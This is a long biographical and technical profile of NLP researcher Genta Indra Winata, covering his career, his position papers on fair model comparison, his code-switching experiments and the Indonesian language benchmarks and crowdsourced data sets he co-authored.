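# Genta Indra Winata: career and research in multilingual AI

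## Career, service and published positions

Genta Indra Winata is an Indonesian researcher in natural language processing, the field that builds computer systems to handle human language. He received his doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2021, then joined the financial-data company Bloomberg, and by May 2024 had moved to the US bank Capital One. Most of his papers are about languages other than English or people who mix two languages when they talk.

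The work bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because a company that tests its model only in English knows rather little about how the model behaves in other languages, such as Javanese. Developers train language models on people's comparisons of answers, so that the models learn to produce the kind people prefer, and use further human judgments to test the result. Most of these judgments are in English. Developers also increasingly use LLM judges, large language models that evaluate the output of other models, but these often fail to generalise outside English, according to Capital One's *NLP research foundations at ICLR 2026* (2026).

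Javanese has tens of millions of speakers but is still a low-resource language, meaning that little digital text or speech is available for training and testing systems. Researchers need a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare how well systems handle such a language. They usually improve a system by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen data set. Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. Winata (2021) points out in *Multilingual Transfer Learning for Code-Switched Language and Speech Neural Modeling* that linguists have no agreed definition of code-switching, and he does not distinguish it from what other writers call code-mixing. One of his examples is "Walking Dead le quita el apetito a cualquiera" ("Walking Dead takes away anyone's appetite"), a Spanish sentence whose subject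 is the English title of a television series. A system that takes the title literally will misinterpret the rest of the sentence.

### From Bandung to Capital One

Winata graduated cum laude in computer science from Institut Teknologi Bandung in Indonesia, where Masayu Leylia Khodra supervised him. His 2015 paper on assigning documents to several categories at once, when some categories have far fewer examples than others, won a best student paper award at the engineering conference ICEEI. He also worked as a marketing technology analyst at Traveloka, an Indonesian travel-booking company.

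Winata received an HKUST fellowship for first-year doctoral students in 2016 and spent four and a half years in Pascale Fung's research group. He writes in his thesis acknowledgments that her talks on empathetic conversational agents and AI for social good had impressed him at the start. He also thanks Steven Hoi and Guangsen Wang, who oversaw his research internship at Salesforce and let him choose his own project. His examiners in April 2021 included Thamar Solorio of the University of Houston, whose papers on code-switching had inspired his own. In 2023 they published a survey of code-switching research with two other authors, with Winata listed first and Solorio last.

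Winata was a Senior Research Scientist at Bloomberg, according to his speaker biography on the conference-video site Underline. He was there by mid-2023, and his work included experiments on adding languages to a model without harming its performance in those it already handled. By 20 May 2024, his GitHub profile listed his affiliation as Capital One AI Foundations in New York. That September, he published a survey of methods for training models on human preferences with co-authors who included three Capital One researchers.

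He has since published regularly at Capital One, and many of his papers there have little to do with multilingual text. Capital One (2025) listed him as an author of four papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One of them, T1, is a set of multi-turn conversations for testing whether a model can plan a series of calls to outside tools, reuse stored results and change the plan midway. Two of the others have interns as first authors. In one, the researchers transfer reasoning skill from one model to another after aligning the two by matching the activity in their layers. In the other, they train small predictors of how hard a problem is, so that each problem goes to the smallest model likely to solve it. This method matched the largest models while using much less computation.

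One of his papers for ACL 2026, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, also deals with choosing among models. It describes a router that picks a model to answer a user's question by looking only at the question. The router learns which models are good at which kinds of question by grouping similar questions and treating agreement among models as a sign of correctness, so it needs no human-marked answers. Capital One's *Advancing AI and NLP Frontiers at ACL 2026* (2026), posted on 30 June, lists him as a company author on this paper and two multilingual benchmarks. It is the most recent evidence of his position at the company, but it does not give his job title.

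Winata has also worked in volunteer research groups. In June 2026 he belonged to Capital One's group on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, and to the groups of three open collaborations, IndoNLP, SEACrowd and BigScience. The collaborations' papers can have dozens of authors, which makes his own contribution hard to measure. His thesis is his work alone, as he stated in a signed declaration. By early 2025 the dblp computer-science bibliography listed sixty conference papers under his name, and on many of them his place in the author list is the only clue to his role. He is tenth of 86 authors on a 2025 benchmark for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that computers use to compare the meaning of texts. The 2023 paper on BIG-bench, a test suite with several hundred authors, lists them alphabetically by first name, so his position there doesn't indicate what he contributed.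 The two companies' publications show which research they chose to release, but what he built for internal use at either one is not public.

### Service, prizes and talks

NLP researchers publish mainly at conferences run by volunteers. Winata was a senior area chair for the industry track of ACL 2023, responsible for papers on interactive systems and question answering. He has also been an area chair for ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by the association's conferences. In 2023 he also helped organise the sixth workshop on computational approaches to code-switching and the third on multilingual representation learning, both at EMNLP, another large NLP conference. He continued organising after he changed employers, and is one of five signatories of the preface to the second workshop on South East Asian language processing, which met online on 20 January 2025 (Wijaya, Aji and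 colleagues, 2025).

Winata's prizes reflect the same interests. *Learning Multilingual Meta-Embeddings for Code-Switching Named Entity Recognition* won the earliest research award of his doctoral years, best paper at the 2019 workshop on representation learning for NLP. IndoNLU, a benchmark for Indonesian, was a regional winner in Facebook's 2020 competition for developer communities. In April 2021 he was nominated for Data Science Indonesia's award for data researchers, according to The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Nomination for DSI Award for Data Researcher Category*. *Retrieval-Free Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Response Generation with Adapters* won the best student paper award at the DialDoc workshop in 2022. The most prominent award came in 2023, when the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics named NusaX, a data set in ten local languages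 of Indonesia, an outstanding paper. Most of these are team prizes, and two come from workshops, which are smaller than the main conferences.

Underline hosts eleven talks on language technology papers that list him as an author, three under one profile and eight under an earlier one. Web and news searches turn up no interview, talk or post in which he discusses AI safety, risk or governance. The opinions he has signed in print are about how researchers should compare models and what academics should work on.

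### The case against "scientific debt"

In *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP*, Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023) object to the way researchers introduce new language models. Winata is the fourth of seven authors, with Bloomberg as his affiliation. The paper concerns pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text by predicting words. A typical study offers a new pre-training method but also uses more text, a larger model and better settings than earlier work, so when the new model performs better, readers can't tell which change was responsible. Similarly, if drug A taken ten times a day works better than drug B taken twice a day, a doctor would want to compare them at equal doses before prescribing either. "Scientific debt" is modelled on "technical debt", software engineers' term for shortcuts they must later repair, and refers to the comparisons that researchers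 skip in the hurry to publish.

To show that the debt is real, the team revisited the famous result of Google's BERT, which in 2018 beat two earlier models, ELMo and GPT-1, by wide margins on GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding. BERT's training task was new. GPT-1 learns to predict each word from the words to its left, and ELMo combines a left-to-right model with a right-to-left one. BERT hides about 15 per cent of the words and predicts them from the context on both sides. But BERT was also trained on more text than either earlier model, and ELMo used an older type of neural network.

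Nityasya and colleagues retrained all three on the same 3.3 billion words, using the same Transformer network of about 110 million parameters and putting similar effort into tuning each. They then fine-tuned every model in full on each GLUE task. They repeated some comparisons with a fifth of the training steps to imitate a project with little computing power. The average scores were as follows.

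| Model | Original paper | Rerun, full training | Rerun, short training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| ELMo (modified in the rerun) | 70.3 | 76.8 | not run |
| GPT-1, left to right | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Left-to-right and right-to-left models, combined after training | none | 76.3 | 75.9 |

ELMo's deficit shrinks from almost nine points to just over one, so most of BERT's original lead over it came from the network, the data and the fine-tuning, and much less from the training task. The bottom row is more surprising. Two simple models that read in opposite directions, trained separately and combined only at their final answers, nearly match BERT after full training and beat it by 1.1 points after short training. Combining two left-to-right models helps much less (75.6 after full training), so the gain depends on the difference in direction. The team attributes the short-run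 result to BERT learning only from the 15 per cent of words it has to guess, while a left-to-right model learns from every word and improves faster early on.

According to the abstract, the older models reach "competitive or better performance than BERT", but they were better only in the short runs; with full training, BERT still came first. The rerun also used an improved ELMo. The team averaged the two directional models' probabilities for each answer, whereas the original merged their internal outputs, and this change improved the score by about half a point in early trials. Despite these two caveats, the original comparison is still flawed because it credited one new idea with the effect of several changes.

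The remedies are mostly routine. Researchers should train at least one version of each model on a standard public body of text, available in several sizes. They should spend as much effort tuning older models as their own, and run ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time. Laboratories should publish a technical description promptly when they release a model. Reviewers should reward papers that explain an existing result as well as papers that set a new record. In response to fears that these steps would slow progress, the team cites research on how large a model should be for a given computing budget. Influential work from 2020 had led laboratories to build ever larger models. More careful experiments in 2022 showed that the amount of training text should grow as well, and smaller models built on that finding then outperformed much larger ones.

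The serious objection is the amount of computing required. Tuning three small models fairly took as much computing as training BERT ten times, about 8,700 hours of graphics-processor time for pre-training alone, and the models were already out of date and covered only one language. Nityasya and colleagues concede all of this, and think it "rather likely" that the gaps would change under other settings. They reply that a limited comparison still removes part of the debt, and that better scaling laws, which predict a large model's performance from smaller runs, could extend the findings.

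The reply is good but limited. A fair comparison of small models exposed a mistake about credit that years of leaderboard results had left uncorrected. The reply is weaker on languages with little text, the subject closest to Winata's own research. Nityasya and colleagues suggest that their short-training result could matter for these languages, but they produced it by stopping early on a large English corpus. Training briefly on plenty of text is different from training repeatedly on the same few texts, and they left the second case to future work. They presented the paper on 10 July 2023 in an oral session of the ACL theme track "Reality Check".

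### What academics should build

The other position paper, *Academics Can Contribute to Domain-Specialized Language Models* (2024), makes a related complaint about leaderboards. dblp lists Mark Dredze first and Winata second among its nine authors. The paper dates from Winata's time at Bloomberg, although it appeared at EMNLP in late 2024, after he had left. Winata's eight co-authors had all worked on BloombergGPT, the company's 2023 language model for finance, so they were arguing for a kind of research they had done themselves.

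Dredze, Winata and their colleagues want academics to return to building and evaluating models for particular domains and tasks, where knowledge of the subject matters more than a large computing budget. They note that commercial models dominate the academic rankings, and that this has pulled research towards general-purpose models, which most university groups cannot afford to build. But a ranking averages over many tasks, and a model with an excellent average may do poorly in a specialist field, where a model built or adapted for that field does better.

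General models keep improving, so a specialist model's lead in 2024 may be gone a year or two later. That is a real problem for the half of the proposal about building models, but much less of one for the half about evaluation. Someone who knows medicine or law still has to decide what a good answer in that field looks like, whichever model gives it, and universities have plenty of such people.

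## Experiments on mixed and unfamiliar languages

Winata's doctoral research started from a shortage of data on mixed-language speech. People switch languages mostly when they talk, and few recordings of this have the transcripts needed to train speech recognisers and language models. English and Mandarin each have plenty of recorded speech and text, but training a system on the two separately gives it few examples of sentences that mix them. Winata tried both making better use of single-language data and generating artificial mixed-language sentences.

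### Where a switch may fall

To generate a realistic mixed sentence, a program needs some idea of where speakers switch languages. A well-known rule called the equivalence constraint, which the linguist Shana Poplack set out in 1980, holds that people tend to switch only where the word order fits the grammar of both languages. Winata illustrates it with the sentence "this is actually belonged to simplified chinese" and its Mandarin counterpart, "zhège qíshí shì shǔyú jiǎntǐ zhōngwén", which is word for word "this actually is belongs-to simplified Chinese". The word order is the same except that Mandarin puts "actually" before "is". The rule allows a speaker to begin in Mandarin and switch after those two words, as in "zhège qíshí shì belonged to simplified Chinese". But "this shì qíshí belonged to simplified Chinese" breaks the rule, because it puts two Mandarin words in English order.

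Earlier programs applied the rule by parsing both sentences into grammatical trees, which works badly for languages as different as English and Mandarin. Winata reduced the rule to a check on word positions. An alignment program links each word to its translation. Two links cross when their words appear in one order in English and the opposite order in Mandarin, and Winata's method cannot switch languages there. Elsewhere it can freely replace words and phrases with their translations.

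Speakers do not always follow such rules. Another of Poplack's rules forbids a switch between a word and its ending, unless the speaker pronounces the word as part of the other language. Yet one of Winata's Indonesian examples contains "daughternya", an English noun with an Indonesian possessive ending. Communities also mix languages differently, and Winata doubted that any set of rules would cover them all.

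### The four methods of the thesis

Winata ran three of his four main experiments on SEAME, a collection of interviews and conversations in which Southeast Asian speakers mix Mandarin and English. SEAME's larger release has about 100 hours of training speech from 138 people. The fourth experiment used tweets in English and Spanish.

He scored language models by perplexity, which is P^(−1/N), where P is the probability the model assigns to a text of N words. A perplexity of 60 means predicting the next word is about as hard as choosing among 60 equally likely words. For speech he used the character error rate, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the transcript, as a percentage of the correct transcript's length. Lower is better for both. F1, the score for the tweets, combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share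 of the right answers it finds, and higher is better.

| Method | Data and measure | Baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Gen | SEAME, perplexity | 65.7 | 59.7 |
| Joint training on syntax and words | SEAME, perplexity | 153.1 | 141.7 |
| Meta-transfer learning | SEAME, character error rate | 34.5% | 30.3% |
| Hierarchical meta-embeddings | English-Spanish tweets, F1 | 62.8 | 67.8 |

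The two perplexity results are not comparable with each other, since Winata split Mandarin into single characters for Pointer-Gen.

Pointer-Gen is a neural network that writes mixed sentences without any rule of grammar. Winata ran the SEAME transcripts through Google's translation system to get an all-English and an all-Mandarin version of each sentence. The network reads both versions and learns to reproduce the mixed original word by word. The probability of each next word *w* is

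P(w) = p · V(w) + (1 − p) · A(w)

where V(w) is its probability in the network's general vocabulary and A(w) is the weight that the network currently gives to that word in the two input sentences. The network sets *p* afresh at each step, so it can either produce a word itself or copy one from the input. By copying from one version and then the other, it picks up where speakers tend to switch.

Winata generated 270,531 sentences this way, three times the number of real ones, and trained a language model on them before training it on the real data. The same procedure with sentences built using the linguistic equivalence constraint gave a perplexity of 61.4, less than two points higher than Pointer-Gen's. At switches from Mandarin into English, the constraint did better, with a perplexity of 107.8 against Pointer-Gen's 127.1. At switches from English into Mandarin, Pointer-Gen's perplexity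 was still above 7,000. Although the method was designed to teach the model about switch points, it helped at least as much with the stretches in a single language.

The second method adds grammatical information. One network predicts the next word's part of speech, using a tag that also marks the language, and passes what it has learned to a second network that predicts the word itself. Winata trained both together on a weighted sum of their errors. The best results on the development data came from giving the grammar task three times the weight of the word task. Feeding the tags to an ordinary model, with no second prediction task, lowered perplexity from 153.1 to 148.4, about two-fifths of the full gain. On the smaller SEAME release, the tags alone produced most of the gain.

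Meta-transfer learning uses separate recordings of English and Mandarin to help train a speech recogniser for speech that mixes the two. Each training step first adjusts a copy of the recogniser on a batch of speech, which may be in one language or mixed. It then measures the copy's error on mixed speech only and uses that error to update the original. Speech in a single language therefore contributes to training only to the extent that it improves recognition of mixed speech.

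The usual method, training on the two languages and then fine-tuning on mixed speech, reached an error rate of 31.2 per cent on mixed speech, less than a point worse than meta-transfer learning. But fine-tuning raised the error on plain English from 11.8 to 63.9 per cent, and on plain Mandarin from 31.3 to 78.1. With meta-transfer learning, the figures were 16.2 and 31.4. Keeping most of its accuracy on the separate languages is a better argument for meta-transfer learning than its small advantage on mixed speech.

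Multilingual meta-embeddings deal with words whose language is unclear. "Cola" is a drink in English and a queue in Spanish, so a system that guesses the language before looking up the word will carry over any wrong guess. Winata instead looked up each word in several languages' embeddings at once and let the network learn how much weight to give each. The hierarchical version adds embeddings for fragments of words and for single letters. He tested the method on finding names of people, places, products and the like. When he removed the English and Spanish embeddings and kept only Catalan, Portuguese, French, Italian and German, the score was still 64.5, above every earlier system he listed. Even with five Celtic languages, the score was 60.9. Names look much alike across European languages, which probably explains part of these results.

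### Small models against large ones

In the tweet experiment, Google's multilingual BERT scored 59.7, eight points below the hierarchical meta-embeddings. That lead did not last when Winata, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2021) compared the method with newer models in *Are Multilingual Models Effective in Code-Switching?* The five data sets covered names and parts of speech in Hindi-English, Spanish-English and two forms of Arabic. Memory here is what a model needs to store its intermediate results for an input of 512 units.

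| Model | Parameters (millions) | Average test score | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, large | 565 | 81.0 | 1,541 |
| Five hierarchical models voting | 45 | 79.2 | not reported |
| XLM-R, base | 278 | 78.8 | 597 |
| Hierarchical meta-embeddings | 36 | 77.6 | 155 |
| Multilingual BERT | 177 | 77.1 | 597 |
| English BERT | 108 | 75.8 | not reported |

The largest model had the highest average score and was about thirteen times the size of the runner-up. The small models slowed down less on long inputs, although the timings exclude text preparation, which takes longer for meta-embeddings. The models' ranking also varied by task. The large version of XLM-R led the five voting models by almost five points on Hindi-English names but trailed them by three on Arabic names. On Spanish-English parts of speech, every model scored about 97, including the BERT trained only on English, so that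 test barely distinguished them.

### What the field had studied

Both of the thesis's language pairs were popular in code-switching research. *The Decades Progress on Code-Switching Research in NLP* (Winata, Aji and colleagues, 2022) covered more than 400 papers from the main archives of text and speech research, which three annotators coded by language, task, data and method. Hindi-English was the most common pair, with 128 papers, followed by Spanish-English with 86 and Chinese-English with 47. Few papers covered three or more languages. Nearly half of the Spanish-English papers came from shared tasks, which are competitions in which every team works on the same data.

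In the text-processing venues, 63 papers dealt with identifying the language of words or passages and 61 with sentiment, but only 13 with translation. Of the 114 papers that introduced a new data set, 72 kept it private. Some of the public sets contain only links to tweets, which stop working when users delete their posts.

Winata and colleagues called for more languages, open data, tests of reasoning and studies of much larger models. They also wanted researchers who fine-tune a model on mixed text to report its scores on single languages, because fine-tuning can cause the kind of forgetting that had ruined the speech recogniser.

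### Forgetting one language while learning another

In an experiment at Bloomberg, Winata, Xie and colleagues (2023) also studied forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Massively Multilingual Continual Learning* tests what happens when a company adds languages to a product one at a time without retraining the whole system for each, which it would like to avoid. Winata is the first of four authors who contributed equally.

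Winata and colleagues trained the base version of XLM-R on one language after another, in random order, and repeated each experiment five times. On one data set, the model had to find names in text in 40 languages. On the other, it had to identify the user's intention in requests to a virtual assistant in 51 languages and pick out details such as a time or place. The sequentially trained model scored 4 to 17 F1 points lower than a model trained on all the languages mixed together.

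Their remedy was to lower the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, whenever training on a new language began. They multiplied the rate by a constant below 1 each time, down to a fixed minimum. They also tried established remedies such as replay, in which the model periodically trains again on stored examples from earlier languages. The table gives the average change in a language's score from when the model learned it to the end of training.

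| Training | Names | Request details | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language after another | −16.9 | −7.9 | −3.2 |
| With replay | −10.8 | −6.0 | −3.2 |
| With a falling learning rate | −4.2 | −5.2 | −1.6 |
| With both | −3.8 | −3.3 | −1.7 |

The falling learning rate beat replay on all three tasks and needs no stored data. When the team combined it with the established remedies, the average score over all languages seen so far levelled off instead of continuing to fall, and scores on languages not yet seen rose as well. This suggests that the model was still learning the later languages. Grouping related languages together in the training order made no difference. Starting with 10 or 30 languages at once helped, but performance still dropped sharply when the next one arrived. The team tested only one fairly small model, so these results are weak evidence of how large the losses would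 be in today's systems.

### From special methods to general models

By 2023 researchers were asking whether a general-purpose language model could handle mixed text from instructions alone. Winata was fourth of five authors on a paper about this question, "Multilingual Large Language Models Are Not (Yet) Code-Switchers". *Lost in the Mix* (2025), a later evaluation of the same ability, cites it. Winata was also eighth of fifteen authors on a 2023 study that prompted models to write mixed text in Southeast Asian languages and had people judge the results. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) describe models of that period as only partly successful, often failing to understand mixed input fully or to answer it properly.

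In 2024 he returned to the equivalence constraint. He and Garry Kuwanto, with two other co-authors, used it to guide a large language model in writing mixed sentences for three language pairs. In 2026 he and his co-authors dropped the constraint and simply instructed a model to keep the grammar of one language or the other. They described methods that depend on word alignment or translation, including his own, as often brittle. His later work has therefore replaced Pointer-Gen as a way of producing mixed text.

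The team used these instructions to build CodeMixQA. They took 1,000 difficult factual questions in English and had a language model rewrite each in four mixed versions, pairing English with twelve other languages. The stated total of 16 variations counts four South Asian languages twice, once in their own script and once in Latin letters. Because every mixed question has an English original, the test can be used to measure how much worse a model does when the languages are mixed.

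GPT-4.1, the strongest of the eleven models tested, fell from an F1 of 40.1 in English to 36.8 on the mixed questions, a loss of 8 per cent. The open model GPT-OSS 120B lost 21 per cent, and the average loss was about 11 per cent. So the claim in the 2023 paper's title no longer holds for a good model, at least when it reads mixed questions, though scores still fell. GPT-4.1 is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so its loss is a poor guide to theirs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because the original questions are in English. Some of the loss on a Korean-English question may come from the Korean, or from mistakes in the rewriting.

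Native speakers also rated samples of the rewritten questions and found them more natural when they followed the grammar of the other language, but models scored slightly better when the questions followed English grammar. Building a benchmark from the versions that models handle best would therefore mean choosing the less natural ones. Yang and Chai's *CodeMixBench* (2025) also uses a GPT model to write mixed versions of existing tests. Winata and colleagues criticise it for replacing words without regard to grammar and list it as having no human evaluation, although *CodeMixBench* includes a human check among its filters.

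For *PingPong*, Farhansyah, Zhafran and colleagues (2026) had groups of two to four people hold 15-minute text chats on an assigned topic, mixing languages wherever it felt natural. They collected 100 conversations in each of five language combinations, including Hausa with English and Javanese with Indonesian and English. They also used GPT-4o to generate conversations on the same topics for comparison. Winata is seventh of the nine authors and one of three senior ones.

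In the two-person chats, people and GPT-4o mixed languages at almost the same rate, scoring 0.53 and 0.54 on the standard index. But across fifty conversations, people replied to specific earlier messages about 658 times, while GPT-4o's speakers did so fewer than three times. Raters found the human chats more natural. Counting language switches, one automatic way to check synthetic text, would not have shown the difference.

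The scores on PingPong are harder to interpret. The team tested small open models on multiple-choice questions with five options, so guessing would give 20 per cent. On the answerable Indonesian-English questions, seven of nine models scored below that, some near 5 per cent, while the same models scored between 84 and 92 per cent on Sundanese mixed with Indonesian and English. Sundanese has far less text online than English or Indonesian, so difficulty with the languages can't fully explain the gap. The models may have chosen "No correct answer" too often, or the questions may be faulty. Farhansyah and colleagues warn against ranking the languages, because each set has different conversations.

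They also conclude that models built for a region generally do better, but the evidence is mixed. The Indonesian model Sahabat-AI beat Google's Gemma 2 by three to five points at sorting the three sets of Indonesian conversations by topic, but stayed within two points of it on the questions. The Arabic model SILMA scored zero on both tasks. Even the human-written text represents a narrow group, since all eleven Indonesian-English contributors were men aged 18 to 24.

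PingPong contains natural conversations but no single-language versions of them, so it can't show how much language mixing lowers a model's performance. CodeMixQA allows that comparison, but its text isn't natural. Researchers could compare performance on natural text by translating the PingPong conversations into one language and asking a current model the same questions about both versions. This would still leave out speech, where most code-switching happens and where Winata began his work.

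## Data sets built with open research communities

For most of Indonesia's languages, researchers lack enough text to train or test a system on sentences in one language, let alone sentences that mix languages. In *One Country, 700+ Languages*, Aji, Winata and colleagues (2022) describe what is missing and why more text alone would not be enough. Winata is the second of twelve authors and one of six who contributed equally.

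Indonesia has 273 million people and more than 700 languages, about a tenth of the world's total. The reference work Ethnologue lists 440 of them as endangered, and many parents now speak Indonesian, the national language, to their children. Even the big local languages have little text online. Javanese has 84 million speakers, about as many as Italian, but in 2021 Wikipedia had more than 3 gigabytes of articles in Italian and less than 50 megabytes in Javanese. Most earlier research on Indonesian languages was also hard to build on because the researchers had not released their data.

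Javanese also varies by region, with more than half the vocabulary differing between some pairs of cities in central and eastern Java. Speakers use different words when addressing elders and superiors. "Not" is *ora* in everyday central Javanese, *gak* in the east and *mboten* in the polite style. Many local languages have no settled spelling. Eastern Javanese speakers write "there is" as *ana*, *ono* or *onok*, and a program that treats these as three words has fewer examples of each to learn from.

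Aji and colleagues had native speakers translate 29 simple sentences into three regional dialects of Javanese and its polite style, then ran language identification programs on the translations. Google's CLD3 recognised 26 of the polite sentences as Javanese, 24 of the central ones and only 16 of the eastern ones. Another program, FastText, recognised 11 central sentences and 2 western ones. The sample is tiny, but the misses matter because engineers use such programs to pick out Javanese text from the web, and the resulting collections will have too little text in the dialects the programs miss.

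Aji and colleagues want researchers to record the dialect and level of politeness in every data set. They recommend translating between Indonesian and each local language, since many people speak both and the vocabularies overlap. They also suggest working more on speech, involving local language groups, and developing small models. They estimate that the whole computer science faculty at Indonesia's top university had fewer than ten graphics processors. They add that language technology may be of little use to people who don't regard the internet as a basic need.

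### Benchmarks for the larger languages

By then, Winata had worked on two benchmarks for the languages with the most text. For *IndoNLU*, Wilie, Vincentio and colleagues (2020) assembled twelve tasks in Indonesian from existing data, including hotel reviews, tweets and news. They fixed which examples were for training and which were for testing so that researchers could compare results. Winata is third of eleven authors, the first four of whom contributed equally. The other seven are Pascale Fung and six researchers from Indonesian universities and companies, including the ride-hailing firm Gojek.

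The team also collected 3.6 billion words of Indonesian text and trained a model, IndoBERT, on it. The larger version averaged 88.4 on sentence classification and 81.3 on word labeling, compared with 88.3 and 81.9 for the large version of XLM-R, a multilingual model. Wilie and colleagues write that models trained on one language did better at sentence classification "by a large margin", but this is true only against older multilingual models. A better argument for IndoBERT is that it did about as well with 335 million parameters as XLM-R did with 561 million.

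They also found some evidence that selecting text carefully improves results. Word embeddings trained on their 23 gigabytes beat embeddings trained on a web crawl of roughly 180 gigabytes on nine of the twelve tasks, though the average gains were small. Other researchers cannot obtain the whole collection, because Twitter's rules prevented the team from sharing the tweets, which make up about 4 per cent of the words.

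*IndoNLG*, by Cahyawijaya, Winata and colleagues (2021), added Javanese and Sundanese and tested whether models could produce text. Its tasks are summarisation, question answering, casual conversation, and translation between Indonesian and three other languages. Winata is second of twelve authors and again one of six equal contributors. Khodra, his supervisor in Bandung, is also an author. The team found no collection of paired Sundanese and Indonesian sentences, so they made one by matching verses from Bible translations, and did the same for Javanese. This gave them just under 6,000 training pairs for each language.

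They scored translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. Their own model, IndoBART, scored 12.4 from Indonesian into Sundanese, while the multilingual mBART, almost five times its size, scored 9.9. Both scored about 26 from Indonesian into Javanese, and a third model, mT5, reached 27.2. A small regional model could therefore keep up with much larger ones. But the test text was Bible verses, and success with formal religious prose is poor evidence that a model could translate informal text such as a restaurant review.

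### NusaX: the same thousand sentences in ten more languages

Winata, Aji and colleagues (2022) built *NusaX* by translating 1,000 Indonesian sentences, mostly from reviews, into ten local languages and English. This gave them a sentiment analysis test and translations between every pair of languages. Winata is the first of fourteen authors on the prize-winning paper, seven of whom contributed equally.

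The NusaX sentences came from an IndoNLU data set of more than 11,000 comments and reviews, from sites such as TripAdvisor, that linguists had labelled positive, negative or neutral. The NusaX team removed abuse and personal details by hand. They also checked whether each label was right and whether the sentence expressed mixed feelings, was politically charged, would be hard to translate or was too closely tied to Bandung and the Sundanese. Of the final 1,000 sentences, 383 are negative, 378 are positive and 239 are neutral.

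Finding translators was difficult. Commercial crowdsourcing sites don't support these languages, so the team asked around on campus forums and in a society of Indonesian polyglots. Candidates translated three sample sentences, and other speakers of the language judged whether they could understand the result. The team recruited two to five translators per language, including a farmer and a man who runs an Islamic boarding school. One translator printed the spreadsheet, filled it in by hand and sent back photographs.

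The translators had to keep the sentiment, the names and all the information. At first they also had to copy the informal spelling, but the team dropped this rule because stretching a word, as in *kangeeeen* for *kangen* ("miss"), can look unnatural in another language. Translators then corrected each other's work, and the team deleted a run of words from 5 per cent of the sentences to check that they were paying attention.

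The authors speak Balinese, Sundanese and Javanese, so they examined 100 corrected translations in each language. Only four of the 300 had needed major changes. In 55 of the Sundanese translations, the checker had replaced an Indonesian word with a Sundanese one. Winata and colleagues suspect this is because Sundanese speakers regularly mix in Indonesian, in which case the corrected text contains less Indonesian than ordinary speech does.

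The table gives F1 scores for sentiment, averaged over the three labels. Logistic regression is a simple statistical method that here learns from the words in each sentence, with no pre-training. The first three columns show models trained on 500 sentences in the language tested. For the last column, the team trained XLM-R on every language except the one tested.

| Language | Logistic regression | IndoBERT, large | XLM-R, large | XLM-R, other languages only |
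|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.9 | 87.3 | 92.6 | 89.9 |
| Indonesian | 74.7 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Banjarese | 75.0 | 83.2 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| Sundanese | 75.8 | 77.2 | 86.0 | 84.4 |
| Javanese | 73.7 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| Minangkabau | 74.8 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| Balinese | 76.3 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Acehnese | 77.4 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Madurese | 74.7 | 77.2 | 74.9 | 78.5 |
| Ngaju | 73.4 | 75.8 | 73.3 | 76.3 |
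| Buginese | 77.2 | 70.9 | 70.0 | 63.7 |
| Toba Batak | 76.3 | 74.0 | 65.5 | 68.8 |
| Average | 75.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

Logistic regression scores between 73 and 78 in every language, so the sentences are about equally hard in all of them. The two pre-trained models range from the mid-60s to the low 90s, and most of that spread must come from their pre-training data. They do worst on Buginese and Toba Batak, which share few words with Indonesian, and logistic regression beats both models on those languages. Both models are old and small by 2026 standards, so the table doesn't show how well current systems handle Buginese.

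NusaX is small. It has 400 test sentences per language, so a score near 80 has a margin of error of roughly four points either way, which is larger than many of the gaps in the table. Winata and colleagues attribute the size to cost and a shortage of translators. They also argue that data sets for languages close to a well-resourced one don't need to be large. The last column supports this on average, since XLM-R did as well without any examples in the language tested. The argument fails for Buginese, which is among the languages least like Indonesian and so most in need of their own data. XLM-R trained without Buginese examples scored 13.5 points below logistic regression on that language.

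Translation scores also depended heavily on how similar a language was to Indonesian. A statistical system, an older approach than neural translation, averaged 34.3 BLEU from the other languages into Indonesian, almost the same as IndoBART's 34.7. The statistical system scored 60.6 from Minangkabau but only 15.2 from Buginese. Copying the Minangkabau sentence unchanged scored 18.1.

Winata and colleagues accept that translated sentences may keep traces of the original wording. They defend translating from Indonesian on the grounds that the people and topics in the reviews are more familiar to speakers of the local languages than those in an English data set would be. They concede that the translators assessed their own fluency, and that the researchers could check it only in languages they themselves spoke. Because so few people worked on each language, each set represents one or two dialects.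 The documentation names these dialects, as Aji and colleagues had recommended, so users can see, for example, that the Buginese is from Sidrap.

### How volunteers earn authorship

*NusaCrowd* asked for help in finding existing data, whereas the NusaX team had recruited translators to create new data. Cahyawijaya, Aji and colleagues (2022) opened the call on 25 June 2022, with Winata fourth of the eleven authors. Volunteers could fill in a form describing a public data set, or write a loader, a short program that downloads the data from its owner's site and converts it to a standard format. They could also report papers whose data were private, and the organisers would ask the owners to release the data.

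Contributors earned points for each task, and anyone with enough points became a co-author. *SEACrowd*, by Lovenia, Mahendra and colleagues (2024), extended the scheme to all of Southeast Asia and added points for reviewing.

| Contribution | NusaCrowd | SEACrowd |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a public data set | 2, plus bonuses | 2, plus bonuses (at most 6) |
| Writing a loader | usually 3 | 3 (6 if difficult) |
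| Reporting a private data set | 1 | 1 |
| Opening a private data set | 3, plus points for describing it | 4, plus bonuses (at most 10) |
| Reviewing a description | no set points | 1 |
| Reviewing a loader | no set points | 2 (4 if difficult) |
| Needed for authorship | 10 | 20 |

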